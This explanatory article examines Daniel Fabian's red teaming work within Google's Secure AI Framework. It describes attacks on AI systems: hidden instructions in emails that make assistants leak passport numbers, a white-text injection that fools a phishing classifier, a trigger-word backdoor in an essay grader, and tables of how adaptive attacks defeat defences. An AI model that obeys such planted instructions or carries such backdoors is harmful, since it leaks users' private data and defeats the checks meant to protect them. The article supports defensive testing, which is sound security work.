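# Daniel Fabian on adversarial testing within Google's Secure AI Framework

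## What is Google's Secure AI Framework, and where does testing sit in it?

The Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is a voluntary set of security principles, risks and controls for AI systems, which Google first published in June 2023. A control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack, such as a restriction on who can copy a model or a filter on what users type into it. Organisations that build or deploy AI can use SAIF to work out what could go wrong and which controls they need. They also have to find out whether those controls work. One way is red teaming, in which security specialists attack their own organisation as a real attacker would, while the defenders, known as the blue team, try to detect and respond to the attack.

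Daniel Fabian leads this work at Google. He was Head of Google Red Teams in July 2023, when *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) presented red teaming as a capability that supports SAIF. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) gives his title as Director, Red Teaming, and describes a traditional red team that often works with an AI Red Team, which has specialist knowledge of attacks on AI. By August 2026 he was again signing as Head of Google Red Teams. *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (Fabian, 2026) describes the core mission as preparing organisations for real-world attackers. Most accounts of what these teams do come from Google.

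Google announced SAIF on 8 June 2023 in a post by two of its security executives, Royal Hansen and Phil Venables, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023). Companies were rushing to add generative models to their products, and Google worried that security would be an afterthought, as it had been with social media. In Axios' *Google lays out its vision for securing AI* (2023), Venables said that ordinary security measures can manage many of the risks of AI, and that organisations should get these basics right while they look for more advanced methods.

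Some risks, however, are specific to AI, and Google named four in the announcement. Attackers can steal a model. They can poison its training data by adding material that changes how the model later behaves. They can extract confidential information that the model has memorised from that data. They can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text or other input so that a model processing it acts against the intent of its user or developer. Google said it wanted an industry standard that would make AI models "secure-by-default", with protection already in place when an organisation starts to use them.

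### The six elements

SAIF began as six broad elements:

1. Expand strong security foundations to the AI ecosystem: adapt the protections and skills an organisation already has, for instance by using the input checks that stop database attacks to hinder prompt injection.
2. Extend detection and response to AI: monitor what goes into and comes out of generative models, and use threat intelligence (information about real attackers, their aims and their methods) to anticipate attacks.
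3. Automate defences: use AI to respond faster, since attackers will probably use it to scale up.
4. Harmonise platform-level controls: give every AI application in the organisation the same protections.
5. Adapt controls and create faster feedback loops: keep testing, and change the defences in response.
6. Contextualise AI risks in business processes: assess the whole process in which an organisation uses a model, including where its data comes from.

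Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, a short implementation guide that accompanied the announcement, describes the elements as levers for an organisation to use together rather than in sequence. The guide says the organisation should first understand its use of AI, assemble a team from across its departments and teach that team the basics of the technology.

Red team exercises come under the fifth element, but some other testing falls under the first and sixth. In its guidance on the first, Google asks organisations to measure whether their controls lower the risk, and under the sixth it recommends automated checks on how well an AI system performs.

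### The fifth element

The element's full title is "Adapt controls to adjust mitigations and create faster feedback loops for AI deployment". A mitigation is a measure that makes an attack less likely or less harmful. Google's announcement begins its description of the element by recommending "constant testing of implementations through continuous learning", so that detection and protection keep up with changing threats. The phrase awkwardly combines testing, which shows whether a defence holds, with learning, which changes the defence. Most of the rest of the description concerns learning.

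Google's first measure is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Here the rewards and penalties are based on security incidents, such as successful attacks, and on user feedback, such as complaints. The next measures are updating the training data and fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples so that it will "respond strategically to attacks". Google does not explain "strategically", but presumably the model should learn to recognise a kind of attack, since learning to refuse one particular prompt would help little against the next. Google also wants model-building software to include more security features, such as detection of anomalous behaviour.

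Google mentions red teaming last, writing that organisations "can also conduct regular red team exercises" to improve "safety assurance" for products that use AI. The word "also" makes the exercises sound like an extra. In a one-page summary of SAIF, Google rewrote the element's opening sentence as an instruction to test constantly but kept "can also".

The implementation guide has a different order. Its first item under the fifth element is an instruction to conduct red team exercises. The next three are to keep up with novel attacks, use machine learning to make detection faster and more accurate (with people overseeing the result), and create a feedback loop. This is only weak evidence that Google put red teaming first, because it phrased nearly every item in the guide as an instruction and never stated that the first item under an element matters most. But it did introduce the guide's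 contents as priorities that organisations need to address, which is firmer than the announcement's "can also". A security manager who had read only the announcement could reasonably have left red teaming for later.

In the guide, Google defines red teaming loosely, as a method in which ethical hackers try to exploit vulnerabilities in an organisation's systems so that the organisation can deal with them before a malicious actor exploits them. This definition would cover almost any authorised hacking. A month later, Fabian and Crisp used the term more narrowly, for the end-to-end simulation of an attacker who pursues a specific goal in a specific scenario. They distinguished it from adversarial testing, which covers tests of single parts of a system, such as a search for prompts that produce bad outputs.

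The feedback loop is the guide's most substantial idea about testing. Security teams usually repair the flaw a tester finds and close the case. Google advises that if a red team discovers a way to misuse an AI system, the organisation should also use that information to improve its defences generally, "rather than focusing solely on remediation". If the organisation learns of a new method of attack from any source, it should add that to its training data.

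Suppose a red team hides an instruction in a shared document, and a company's AI assistant reads it and sends a private file to an outsider. If the company only blocked the team's exact wording, an attacker could get through with a paraphrase. Under the feedback loop, the company would also protect against attacks the red team hadn't tried. The developers would train the assistant on many documents with hidden instructions, the blue team would write an alert for assistants that send files to unfamiliar recipients, and the owners of other products would check theirs for the same weakness.

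Google advised organisations to consider how feedback would reach their protections and how quickly they could adjust those protections in response. It did not set a deadline, assign the work to a particular team or propose a way to measure whether defences had improved. The feedback loop was sound advice in 2023, but an organisation could claim to follow it with very little evidence.

### From elements to a list of controls

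Over the next two years Google made SAIF more specific and handed part of it to an industry body. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) announced the body's launch on 18 July 2024. Its founding members included Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and OASIS Open, a standards consortium, hosts it. One of CoSAI's first tasks was to develop a taxonomy of AI security risks and controls, along with a checklist and a scorecard for organisations to judge their own readiness.

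On 24 October 2024, Adkins and Venables (2024) introduced Google's own checklist in *SAIF Risk Assessment*. It is a questionnaire that produces a tailored list of risks and suggested controls. They also introduced a map of how different risks arise during the development of an AI system. They described the questionnaire as a way to turn SAIF from a conceptual framework into something practitioners could act on.

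In the summer of 2025, Google promised in *A summer of security* to donate SAIF data to CoSAI. OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) announced the donation on 16 September. The donation included a risk map that now carries CoSAI's name, and CoSAI (2025) committed to keep updating and expanding it.

*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) introduced SAIF 2.0 on 6 October 2025. SAIF 2.0 extended the framework to AI agents, which can use software tools and take actions for a user. It added a map of agent risks and three principles for Google's own agents: each must have a well-defined human controller, its powers must be limited, and people must be able to observe its actions and planning. Kotsovinos and Flynn also counted the donation to CoSAI as part of SAIF 2.0, although OASIS Open had announced the donation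 three weeks earlier.

Testing is a small part of the questionnaires. Google's *Risk Self Assessment* has thirteen questions, one of which is whether an organisation performs adversarial testing and training to make its models and applications more resistant to hostile inputs. The answer relates to five of SAIF's fifteen risks, including prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive data. No question is about red teaming. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* covers seven areas, the last of which is whether the organisation has tried prompt injection attacks on its agent. Google explains how the measures in the other six areas reduce risk, but for testing it only repeats the question.

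Red teaming has a more definite position in Google's full list of controls. Curry and Beanish go through that list one control at a time in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*. Curry and Chuvakin (2026) presented the paper to customers in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* in January 2026. The paper is partly a catalogue of Google's services, but it also gives the wording of each control. The controls fall into six categories: data, infrastructure, model, application, assurance and governance. Testing by attack appears in two of them.

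"Adversarial Training and Testing" is a model control meant to make models "robust to adversarial inputs" in the applications that use them. Testers write prompts intended to draw harmful, biased or unsafe outputs from a model, and developers use the results to train it further. "Red Teaming" is an assurance control meant to identify security and privacy improvements through "self-driven adversarial attacks on AI infrastructure and ...". It covers much more than the model. For instance, an attacker might reach a company's training data through a stolen password, a route that testing with prompts would not reveal.

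Security assurance means checking that controls work as intended, rather than building them. Grzelak, Olive and Pande (2025), in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, compare it to quality assurance in a factory, where inspectors examine both the finished goods and the production process. On this view, a red team exercise checks the other controls, including adversarial training. Curry and Beanish accordingly treat assurance controls as universal, applying at every stage of an AI system's life. This may be why the self-assessment, whose questions link particular controls to particular risks, does not ask about red teaming.

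The category includes three other controls. Vulnerability management continually tests and monitors live systems for security and privacy flaws, including old ones that have returned. Threat detection sends an alert when somebody attacks, and incident response deals with the attack. In their account of assurance, Grzelak and colleagues combine detection with response and add threat intelligence, which supplies red teams with the tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs, the field's term for how attackers behave) of real adversaries.

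The paper also explains that AI needs red teams more than conventional software does because automated tests are somewhat less effective for AI. A large language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so passing a test several times offers less assurance than it would for ordinary code. Testing a sample of inputs also cannot rule out that some other, maliciously crafted input will succeed. Fabian did not write the paper, but he is among those thanked in it for ideas and feedback.

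The fifth element combined red team exercises with retraining a model on the attacks that succeeded against it. The new list puts retraining under the model controls and red team exercises under assurance. Curry and Beanish mention feedback loops in both places. Google still keeps the six elements on its SAIF page, so the new list has not replaced them. But red teaming is now a separate control, whereas the announcement had offered it as an option at the end of a paragraph. SAIF is not binding, so this remains advice for outside organisations.

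The two controls are less distinct in practice than on the list. Curry and Beanish write that both researchers and "dedicated AI Red Teams" carry out Google's adversarial testing by trying to break its models. Under red teaming, they describe an internal AI Red Team that simulates real-world attacks before products are released. By Google's account, then, its red teamers do both jobs. Fabian and Crisp had divided the work more sharply in 2023, saying that the engineers who build a product should do an adequate level of adversarial testing themselves, and that the red team's simulations should supplement and improve that work.

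## What does Fabian mean by red teaming, and why does he think it is needed?

Fabian and Crisp reserve "red teaming" for simulations of a whole attack, as opposed to adversarial testing of individual parts. The red team plays a particular adversary, such as a nation state, a criminal or a malicious employee, and tries to reach that adversary's goal by whatever route works.

The term "red teaming" comes from American war games of the early 1960s, in which red stood for the Soviet Union and a blue team defended the United States. In August 2023 Fabian and three colleagues explained the modern version to hackers at the DEF CON conference. In their slides, *AI red teaming tradecraft*, Brunner, Fabian and colleagues give prompting a model for toxic or biased output as an example of adversarial testing. Their example of red teaming is a crime group that coordinates its attacks to get past an automated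 system for preventing abuse. The red team has to decide who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do, and it assumes that they act "rationally and economically". That assumption keeps the exercise realistic, because an economical attacker won't spend months on a clever attack against a model if a stolen password will do.

Fabian and Crisp acknowledge that other people use the words differently. Shrivastava (2023) reported in the Forbes article *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI* that OpenAI's "red team" included a Kenyan lawyer who typed prompts to see whether its models would produce stereotypes about Africans and Muslims. Fabian would call this adversarial testing.

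### Four goals and a modest claim

Google's AI Red Team has four goals, according to Fabian and Crisp. It assesses how simulated attacks would affect users and products, and looks for ways to increase resilience. It tries to bypass the new AI defences in Google's core systems. It uses its results to improve detection, and its exercises give the defenders practice. It also tries to help developers understand the risks of the AI they use, and to encourage the organisation to invest in the controls that those risks justify.

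The last goal calls for some caution. Brunner and colleagues describe red teamers as "storytellers" who use compelling narratives to connect security risk with business impact. A good story may persuade a manager to fix a neglected flaw, but telling it makes the team an advocate as well as a tester, and an attack that is described vividly may still be unlikely.

Fabian and Crisp give red teams "a central role" in their title, but their text calls red teaming "only one tool in the SAIF toolbox". They name others that a safe deployment needs, including penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), security auditing and quality assurance. They consider automated adversarial testing a foundational building block of SAIF. They also expect most attacks on real AI systems to be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats. Google's breach investigators at Mandiant later found much the same.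 Their *AI risk and resilience* (2026), published in March, describes the most pressing challenges as foundational ones and only rarely as novel attacks on AI, such as model theft.

Brunner and colleagues also match the testing to the product. They think an ordinary red team may be enough for a programming interface to a model, and they reserve the full combination of ordinary red teaming, AI red teaming and adversarial testing for products with a model inside. Google went further when it announced the July report, recommending regular exercises for every organisation to help secure critical AI in large public systems.

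Some of Fabian's arguments for red teaming justify testing a finished product, which its own engineers could do. Others justify simulating a whole attack against people who are trying to stop it.

### Models inside products

By 2023 researchers had studied attacks on machine learning for more than a decade and had published hundreds of papers. Much of this work took place under laboratory conditions, and Fabian and Crisp warn that some of the attacks don't work on deployed systems. Other attacks are "fairly benign" against an isolated model but can be catastrophic when the model is part of a larger product, particularly one with access to sensitive data.

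In two of their invented examples, an attacker adds faint noise to a photograph so that a classifier mistakes what it shows. One attacker gets their own face into a website's gallery of celebrities. The other gets prohibited pictures past a social network's filter for unsafe images. The second attack does more harm but is harder to carry out. The website uses an open-source model, so its attacker can calculate the noise directly, whereas the social network's attacker has to practise on a substitute model and hope the noise also fools the real one. The social network therefore couldn't judge how much danger it was in from a laboratory test that assumed access to the model.

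By March 2026 Fabian had made the point more strongly, writing with Rosenblatt that the "vast majority" of AI security issues appear only once a model is part of a product and able to act. They don't give a count, but a model alone can only produce output, and the harm depends on what other software does with it. If somebody hides an instruction in an email, an assistant that can only summarise will at worst write a misleading summary, but one that can also send email may forward the user's private messages.

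This is a good argument for testing products, but not for red teaming in particular. Grzelak and colleagues agree that layers which pass separate tests can still be vulnerable in combination, and they propose attacking the integrated product in a simulated environment that closely resembles real conditions. A product's engineers could do this without inventing an adversary or involving the blue team.

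### Attacks in several steps

Attackers can compromise a model through weaknesses in the systems around it. Fabian and Crisp imagine a language model that grades essays. Its developers have protected it against prompt injection but have forgotten to restrict who can modify it, so a student retrains it to give the best grade to any essay containing the word "Serendipity". Tests with prompts would have missed this route, as they would a stolen password. Fabian and Rosenblatt add that real adversaries ignore the boundaries between an organisation's teams, attacking the AI when that is the easiest route and using ordinary methods when it isn't.

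In 2023 Fabian and Crisp thought combined attacks were "likely", and their prediction has come true. The September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes an intrusion at a software company in which the attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned. The attacker then used the developer's session to steal access tokens, spread a worm across about 100 internal code repositories and take the source code of the company's products.

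A much larger case followed. Betz (2026), in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist*, reported in November that the cryptocurrency exchange had traced the theft to a multistage attack involving an employee's compromised computer and an internal AI tool. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, adds that the attack also involved a tampered developer tool. This is Binance's own account, and neither case proves that a red team would have found the weakness in time. But separate tests of the AI tool, the computer and the hiring process would each have covered only part of the attack, and nobody would have been responsible for checking how an attacker could combine them.

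### Practice for the defenders

A red team exercise also tests the people whose job is to notice an attack. Fabian and Crisp want defenders to detect attacks early and respond appropriately, and an exercise lets them practice. Of the benefits of red teaming, this is the hardest to get from a cheaper test. An engineer can try ten thousand prompts on a test copy of a model without learning whether an analyst would have seen the alert, understood it and shut off the right account.

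Fabian and Rosenblatt say that Google's red and blue teams compare notes after an exercise to establish what the blue team detected and missed. This gives direct evidence of how well the defenders perform, but only against the attacks the red team chose. Fabian and Crisp describe the early results as "highly successful" but give no detection rates or response times, so readers have to take that description on trust.

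### Few real attacks to learn from

Security teams usually build their defences on a long record of past breaches. Fabian and Rosenblatt argue that AI has no such record, because of the "fortunate rarity (so far)" of real attacks, and that this makes red teaming one of Google's most vital tools for preparing. This seems slightly at odds with the DEF CON slides, where Brunner and colleagues had already described a "growing number of real-world attacks" in 2023. The number may have grown and still been small, but neither source gives a figure.

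The claim soon became dated. In March 2026, the same month Fabian and Rosenblatt made it, Mandiant responded to numerous break-ins linked to a single group of attackers, which had more than half a dozen ways to exploit AI tools and open-source software, including prompt injection against coding assistants and security scanners. Coker (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, reported that by September Google considered AI coding tools to have significantly expanded the risks in the software supply chain, meaning the outside code and tools developers rely on. Defenders of such tools now have a short breach history, but Fabian's argument still holds for kinds of attack that nobody has yet seen in the wild.

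One objection is that if real attacks are rare, a red team may not know what a realistic one looks like. Fabian partly conceded this in an August 2023 interview for Help Net Security's *Google’s AI Red Team*. He said threat intelligence on AI was "still a bit scarce", so his team supplemented it with its own view of what attackers might target in future. Three years later, he described intelligence on the AI agents that attackers are building as "currently limited".

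Because real attacks are rare, "realistic" partly means what Google's red teamers think is realistic. Their guesses are informed, since they follow the research and know where Google is adding AI to its products. But specialists may overrate the attacks that interest them, and people who know a system from the inside may find routes that no outsider would. The rarity of real attacks therefore makes exercises both more valuable and harder to get right. Guessing is still better than waiting for a breach, and an organisation can limit the problem by recording which parts of an exercise the team copied from real adversaries and which it made up.

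### Why clean tests prove little

Grzelak and colleagues warn about relying on a few clean tests but don't quantify the effect. A simple illustration shows how large it can be.

Suppose that a certain kind of attack on an AI assistant succeeds in 1% of tries, and that the tries are independent. A developer who runs 50 tests has a chance of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of seeing no successful attacks. An attacker who makes 300 tries has a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of succeeding at least once. The developer would need 300 tests to have the same chance of finding the flaw. After 50 tests with no successful attacks, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the attack's success rate is below about 6%.

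Even this understates the developer's problem, because it assumes that each attempt is equally likely to make the model fail, whether a tester or an attacker makes it. A test set measures how often the model fails on inputs the tester thought of, but an attacker needs only one input on which it fails often, and can search for it.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) give a small example of such a search. They began with a crude instruction that made Google's Gemini 2.0 model send a user's passport number to an attacker in 4% of test conversations. A program then randomly changed the instruction's spelling and capitalisation and kept whichever version worked best. After 100 steps, the instruction worked in 32% of conversations not used in the search. That increase reduces the number of independent tries an attacker needs for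 a 95% chance of at least one success from about 74 to eight.

The arithmetic applies to red teams too, and people cannot make as many tries as a program can. But a red team deliberately searches for the bad input and then examines how much damage it does. Some defences avoid the problem altogether. For instance, Grzelak and colleagues recommend restricting an agent to a narrow list of tools, a limit that holds whatever the model answers.

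### Fixed and adaptive attacks on Gemini

In a study separate from Fabian's exercises, Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind also measured how much it matters whether an attacker can adapt. They call their method "automated red-teaming", but by Fabian's definitions it is adversarial testing, because it covers only one step of an attack on one component.

They gave Gemini tools for handling email or a calendar, and invented conversations that contained private information, such as a passport number. The user then asked for something harmless, such as a summary of the latest email. That email contained a hidden instruction to pass the private information on. An attack counted as a success only if Gemini used the right tool to send the right information to a place where the attacker could read it. The attacker couldn't see the conversation, so the same instruction had to work across many conversations.

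Three automated methods searched for effective instructions by trying one, measuring the response and revising the instruction. In every scenario, at least one method succeeded in more than 70% of test cases against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences. A highly successful instruction cost less than $10 to find.

Shi and colleagues then tested eight defences in one of the calendar scenarios. They first used fixed attacks, with instructions that the search had developed against the undefended model. Then they reran the search with each defence in place, so that the attacks could adapt to it. The table gives the success rate of whichever of the three methods did best.

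| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | Describes such attacks to the model and shows it some | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text and tells the model to distrust instructions in it | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the outside text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the outside text, not to expose private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
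| Perplexity filter | Flags text that is statistically unusual | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks the model whether it is under attack | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved data classifier | Has another model check whether the response obeys the outside text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User instruction classifier | Has another model check whether the response fits the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Across 24 comparisons (three methods against eight defences), the adaptive attack did better than the fixed one in 15, equally well in one and worse in eight. Some differences were large. Against spotlighting, one method scored 18% with fixed attacks and 82% when it could adapt. Where adapting made the attack worse, Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model gave the search poor feedback, so it missed attacks that would have worked. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee that a defence is secure,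 even when the attack is adaptive.

The warning and the user instruction classifier worked well, but the warning could hinder a user who wants the assistant to share private details with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues also think such defences probably benefit from the test being simple, since the attacker needs the model to take only one extra action.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. Shi and colleagues tested it on a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, and the success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. But the best of the new adaptive attacks succeeded 53.6% of the time in the email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario, which used a tool that Google had left out of the training. The 18% and 94.6% figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers a large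 mixture of attacks and the second covers the best single instruction in one scenario. Still, Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

The training reduced success rates by an average of about 47 percentage points across the three methods and both scenarios. When Shi and colleagues added the warning to Gemini 2.5, the 94.6% success rate fell to 6.2%. They tested only the core model, without the further safeguards in Google's products, and rates for models from 2025 are a poor guide to current ones.

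These results strongly support Fabian's case for testing against an opponent who responds to the defence, but they give much weaker support for human red teams, because programs carried out nearly all of the attacks. People found the first successful injections against Gemini in this test environment, but Shi and colleagues soon learned that manual work couldn't keep pace with the development of new models.

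### What a failed attack proves

A red team that attacks a product for a month without success hasn't shown that the product is secure. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, told Shrivastava that nobody can ever call a computer secure, and that the most anyone can say is "we tried and we can't break it". Fabian said in the same article that adversaries have a portfolio of attacks and move on to the next when one fails. A real adversary's attacks may well include something the red team never tried.

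Schneier's point means that an exercise can't prove a product secure, but a failed attack is still some evidence of security. If skilled testers with inside knowledge spent a month on a product without success, an outsider will probably need longer and may decide that the attack isn't worth the effort. The strength of this evidence depends on who tried, for how long and with what access, which Fabian and Crisp don't report for any exercise. A successful attack is much easier to interpret because it proves that there is at least one way in.

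Fabian and Crisp recommend that red teams retest earlier targets whenever they develop a new technique, because the technique may uncover weaknesses that the previous exercise missed.

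## How does an exercise run, and how do its findings improve defences?

Google's AI Red Team begins an exercise by setting out the identity, abilities and aims of the attacker it will play. It bases this profile on threat intelligence as far as possible and keeps to it throughout the exercise. In *Google expert reveals*, an episode of the Swiss Cyber Security Days Talk podcast recorded at a conference in Bern, Fabian said that state-backed hackers essentially work nine to five, with bosses, performance reviews and goals to meet. This supports the team's assumption that attackers act economically.

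The team then works out how this attacker might reach the goal. One step is rarely enough, so it carries out several attacks, each bringing it closer. Fabian told Help Net Security that this often takes more research when the target is an AI system. In an ordinary exercise, hackers who find a possible flaw can usually start exploiting it right away. An attack on a model may exist only in theory, so the team first has to find out how to make it work.

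Fabian and Crisp list six types of attack on AI that they consider realistic enough to simulate:

- Prompt attacks: putting instructions for the model into an email, document or other input.
- Training data extraction: getting a model to reproduce private details from its training data word for word.
- Backdooring: secretly altering a model so that a trigger, such as a particular word, produces the output the attacker wants.
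- Adversarial examples: changing an input, often in ways people can't see, so that the model misreads it.
- Data poisoning: tampering with training data, where control of 0.01% of a dataset may be enough.
- Exfiltration: stealing a model by copying its file, or imitating it by training another model on its answers.

Fabian and Rosenblatt gave the same six in March 2026, although they say the team revises the list as threats change.

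Anyone can send a prompt to a public product, but an attacker who wants to put a backdoor into a company's model usually has to get inside the company's network first. The AI Red Team relies on the security red team for this access. The security team once modified plasma globes, desk ornaments that plug into a computer's USB port, by adding a chip that made each one pose as a keyboard. It sent them as gifts to employees marking five years at Google. When some of the employees plugged them in, the chips typed commands that gave the team control of their computers. Fabian described to Help Net Security a fictional follow-up in which the AI Red Team uses such access to put a backdoor into a model. The earliest sign of that attack would be an unfamiliar keyboard on the computer of an employee who might not work on AI.

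In the podcast, Fabian roughly estimated that 5 to 10% of a hacker's attacks succeed. At that rate, a chain of three steps would take 30 to 60 attempts on average, and the blue team could notice any of them. If the defenders had only a 5% chance of spotting each attempt, independently of the others, they would spot at least one of 30 about 79% of the time and at least one of 60 about 95% of the time. Because most attempts fail, a blue team that ignores failed attacks misses most of its chances to detect the attacker.

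### Rules of engagement

According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, the team can attack only systems, services and devices that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages. It can't coerce, bribe or threaten anyone. It must never touch real customer data, even if it finds a flaw that would let it. Fabian told Swiss Cyber Security Days Talk that the team's rules also forbid physical attacks, and that the team tests its attack code beforehand so that an exercise doesn't crash a working system.

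When the red team needs a victim, it creates a synthetic account. If the victim is supposed to live in a particular country, the team asks someone to open a test Gmail account from an IP address there, because the blue team uses such details to decide whether an attack is real.

These rules make exercises safer but less realistic. Real attackers can go through a supplier, as they did with a poisoned software package in the intrusion Mandiant investigated. Google's red team can't break into a supplier's systems, though it could start an exercise at the point where poisoned software reaches Google.

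The red team keeps a detailed activity log throughout the exercise. This auditable record protects live systems and the red teamers themselves, and it helps the blue team tell the exercise from a real attack. Fabian and Rosenblatt don't say when the blue team may consult the log. The timing matters because defenders may respond differently if they know their colleagues triggered the alert.

Afterwards, the teams compare the log with what the blue team detected. If no system recorded a missed step, the company needs better records. If a system recorded it but raised no alert, the company needs a new detection rule. If an analyst dismissed the alert, the company needs better training or fewer false alarms.

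The red team then writes up the exercise as an attack narrative. Fabian told Help Net Security that its readers include the detection and response teams, the owners of the targeted systems and Google's leadership.

### An example: the phishing filter

In "Angler's Luck", one of the cases that Fabian and Crisp invented, a phisher sends fraudulent emails to trick people into giving away passwords or money. A webmail service uses a general-purpose language model to classify each incoming email as "phishing" or "legitimate" so it can warn users. The phisher suspects this but doesn't know the details. They add a paragraph to the email, in white text on a white background, that tells the model to classify the email as legitimate. The recipient can't see the paragraph, but the model still receives it. The phisher loses nothing if the model ignores the instruction, but if the model follows it, the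 service won't warn the recipient.

Fabian and Crisp don't explain how to repair this filter, but some common measures would do little. Access controls can't keep the phisher out, because anybody can send an email. Rejecting any answer other than the two permitted labels wouldn't stop the attack either, because the phisher wants one of those labels.

Cleaning the input would help more. Grzelak and colleagues recommend filters that follow fixed rules, such as allowing only a safe subset of HTML, the code that controls how an email looks. Developers can test such a filter separately from the model, and it behaves the same way every time. Here, it could remove invisible text before the model reads the email. The service could also treat invisible text as a sign of phishing, so that attackers would risk detection by using it. It could only be one sign among several, though, because many legitimate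 newsletters also contain hidden text.

The underlying weakness is that the model can't reliably tell the email it should judge from instructions it should follow. A filter for white text won't stop an instruction in the small print of a long message. The service therefore shouldn't let the model's verdict overrule other evidence, such as a link to a known fraudulent site. A second model could check the first one's answers, but Grzelak and colleagues warn that an attack can sometimes pass through the first model to the one checking it.

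### From finding to fix

The 2023 guide called for organisations to create a feedback loop but didn't specify who should do what. Grzelak and colleagues set out these roles. Threat intelligence staff tell the red team how real adversaries work, and the red team builds exercises from this. The vulnerability management team creates automatic tests for the new flaws that exercises uncover. The detection and response team decides which new alerts it needs for any remaining risk. Developers take the attack into account when they design later versions of the product, and remediation work fixes the flaw itself. Once an automatic test can find a flaw, the red team no longer has to look for it by hand and can concentrate on new attacks.

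For the phishing filter, the automatic test might send hidden instructions to every product that passes emails to a model. The new alert might go off when many emails contain similar instructions, and a new design rule might require that models receive only what the recipient sees.

Grzelak and colleagues write that remediation "permanently" addresses the issues the teams find, but Fabian and Crisp warn that some attacks may not have simple fixes. Their most useful lesson is that ordinary access controls greatly reduce the risk of many attacks, particularly data poisoning and backdoors, because the attacker must be able to change the data or the model. In their essay-grading example, such controls would have been enough to keep the student out. Defenders can also detect many attacks on AI the same way they detect other intrusions.

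Prompt attacks are harder to defend against because the attacker may be using the product in the normal way. Fabian and Crisp recommend several layers of defence against them, with checks on the model's inputs and outputs. Royal Hansen repeated this advice in an interview for *The Prompt* (Venables, 2023) and also applied it to harmful content, which the AI Red Team has worked with Google's Trust and Safety team to prevent.

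When a finding has no simple fix, the AI Red Team works with Google's researchers on new approaches. Fabian also told Help Net Security that Google doesn't launch a feature it can't launch safely, "regardless of how cool it might be". Outsiders can't check this without knowing which features Google has held back. The promise also depends on how much remaining risk Google considers safe, since it has launched products that read untrusted text even though it had no complete defence against prompt injection.

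### Prompt injection in Google Workspace

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google deals with indirect prompt injection in Workspace, its set of email, document and other office products. Gavish says prompt injection requires ongoing work rather than a one-time fix.

Google collects new attacks from four sources. Specialised human teams carry out attacks based on realistic user profiles and work with product teams on the weaknesses they find. Programs generate attacks and keep refining them. Outside researchers report attacks for rewards, sometimes at live events where they can try features before release. Google also looks for attacks that others have published. Its security staff reproduce each one, check that it is new, classify it and assign it to somebody.

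Google then uses a system called Simula to generate variants of the attacks, which it uses to improve its defences. Fixed rules, such as making the user confirm an action, are the quickest to change because staff only need to update a setting. It takes longer to retrain the models that detect attacks, or to train Gemini itself to ignore planted commands. Google also rewrites the instructions for its defensive language models.

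Human testers can think of a new route into a product, and automated programs can then try far more versions of the attack than people could, as in the earlier Gemini study.

To measure an improvement, Google runs simulated attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and again with it off. This is a good way to isolate the effect of a change, but the attacks come from the synthetic data, so the comparison mainly measures protection against variants of attacks Google already knows. The Gemini study found that such a test can overestimate how well a defence will work against new attacks. Gavish says that Google also uses the automated attackers to check its defences, which should help, but gives no success rates for either kind of test. The only figure given is a 75% boost to the generation of synthetic data, which doesn't measure how safe users are.

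### Unpublished results

Google also publishes little about the results of its red team exercises. It doesn't say how many it runs, how often they succeed or how long it takes to fix what they uncover. Fabian told Help Net Security in 2023, "We can't speak to specific exercises". The plasma globe exercise is an exception, but it targeted employees' computers rather than AI. His estimate of 5 to 10% applies to individual attempts, so it doesn't show how often the team reaches its final goal.

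Google probably has at least some of this information. Brunner and colleagues describe the red team as a "data provider" that keeps data across exercises to show how effective the defences are, although they call the data qualitative. Publishing a typical repair time would help attackers very little, unlike publishing details of an unfixed flaw. Without such figures, outsiders can see that Google has a process for turning findings into fixes, but they can't tell how well it works.

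### Attackers who use AI agents

In August 2026, Fabian called attackers who use AI agents the biggest blind spot for blue teams. He thinks criminals who attack many targets, such as ransomware groups and brokers who sell access to hacked networks, have the most reason to adopt agents. They can accept some clumsiness in exchange for speed and scale. Attackers with a carefully chosen target are more hesitant, because an unpredictable agent might attract attention and lose them access that was hard to get.

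The speed of agents is the main problem for defenders. Once inside a network, an agent can read the company's documentation, find a password left on a disk and move on to other computers. Fabian says that agents often reach their goal before an analyst has time to review the alert. He wants defenders to ask whether they can tell malicious agents from the ones their employees use, whether their detection works in close to real time, and whether their countermeasures have to wait for a person's approval.

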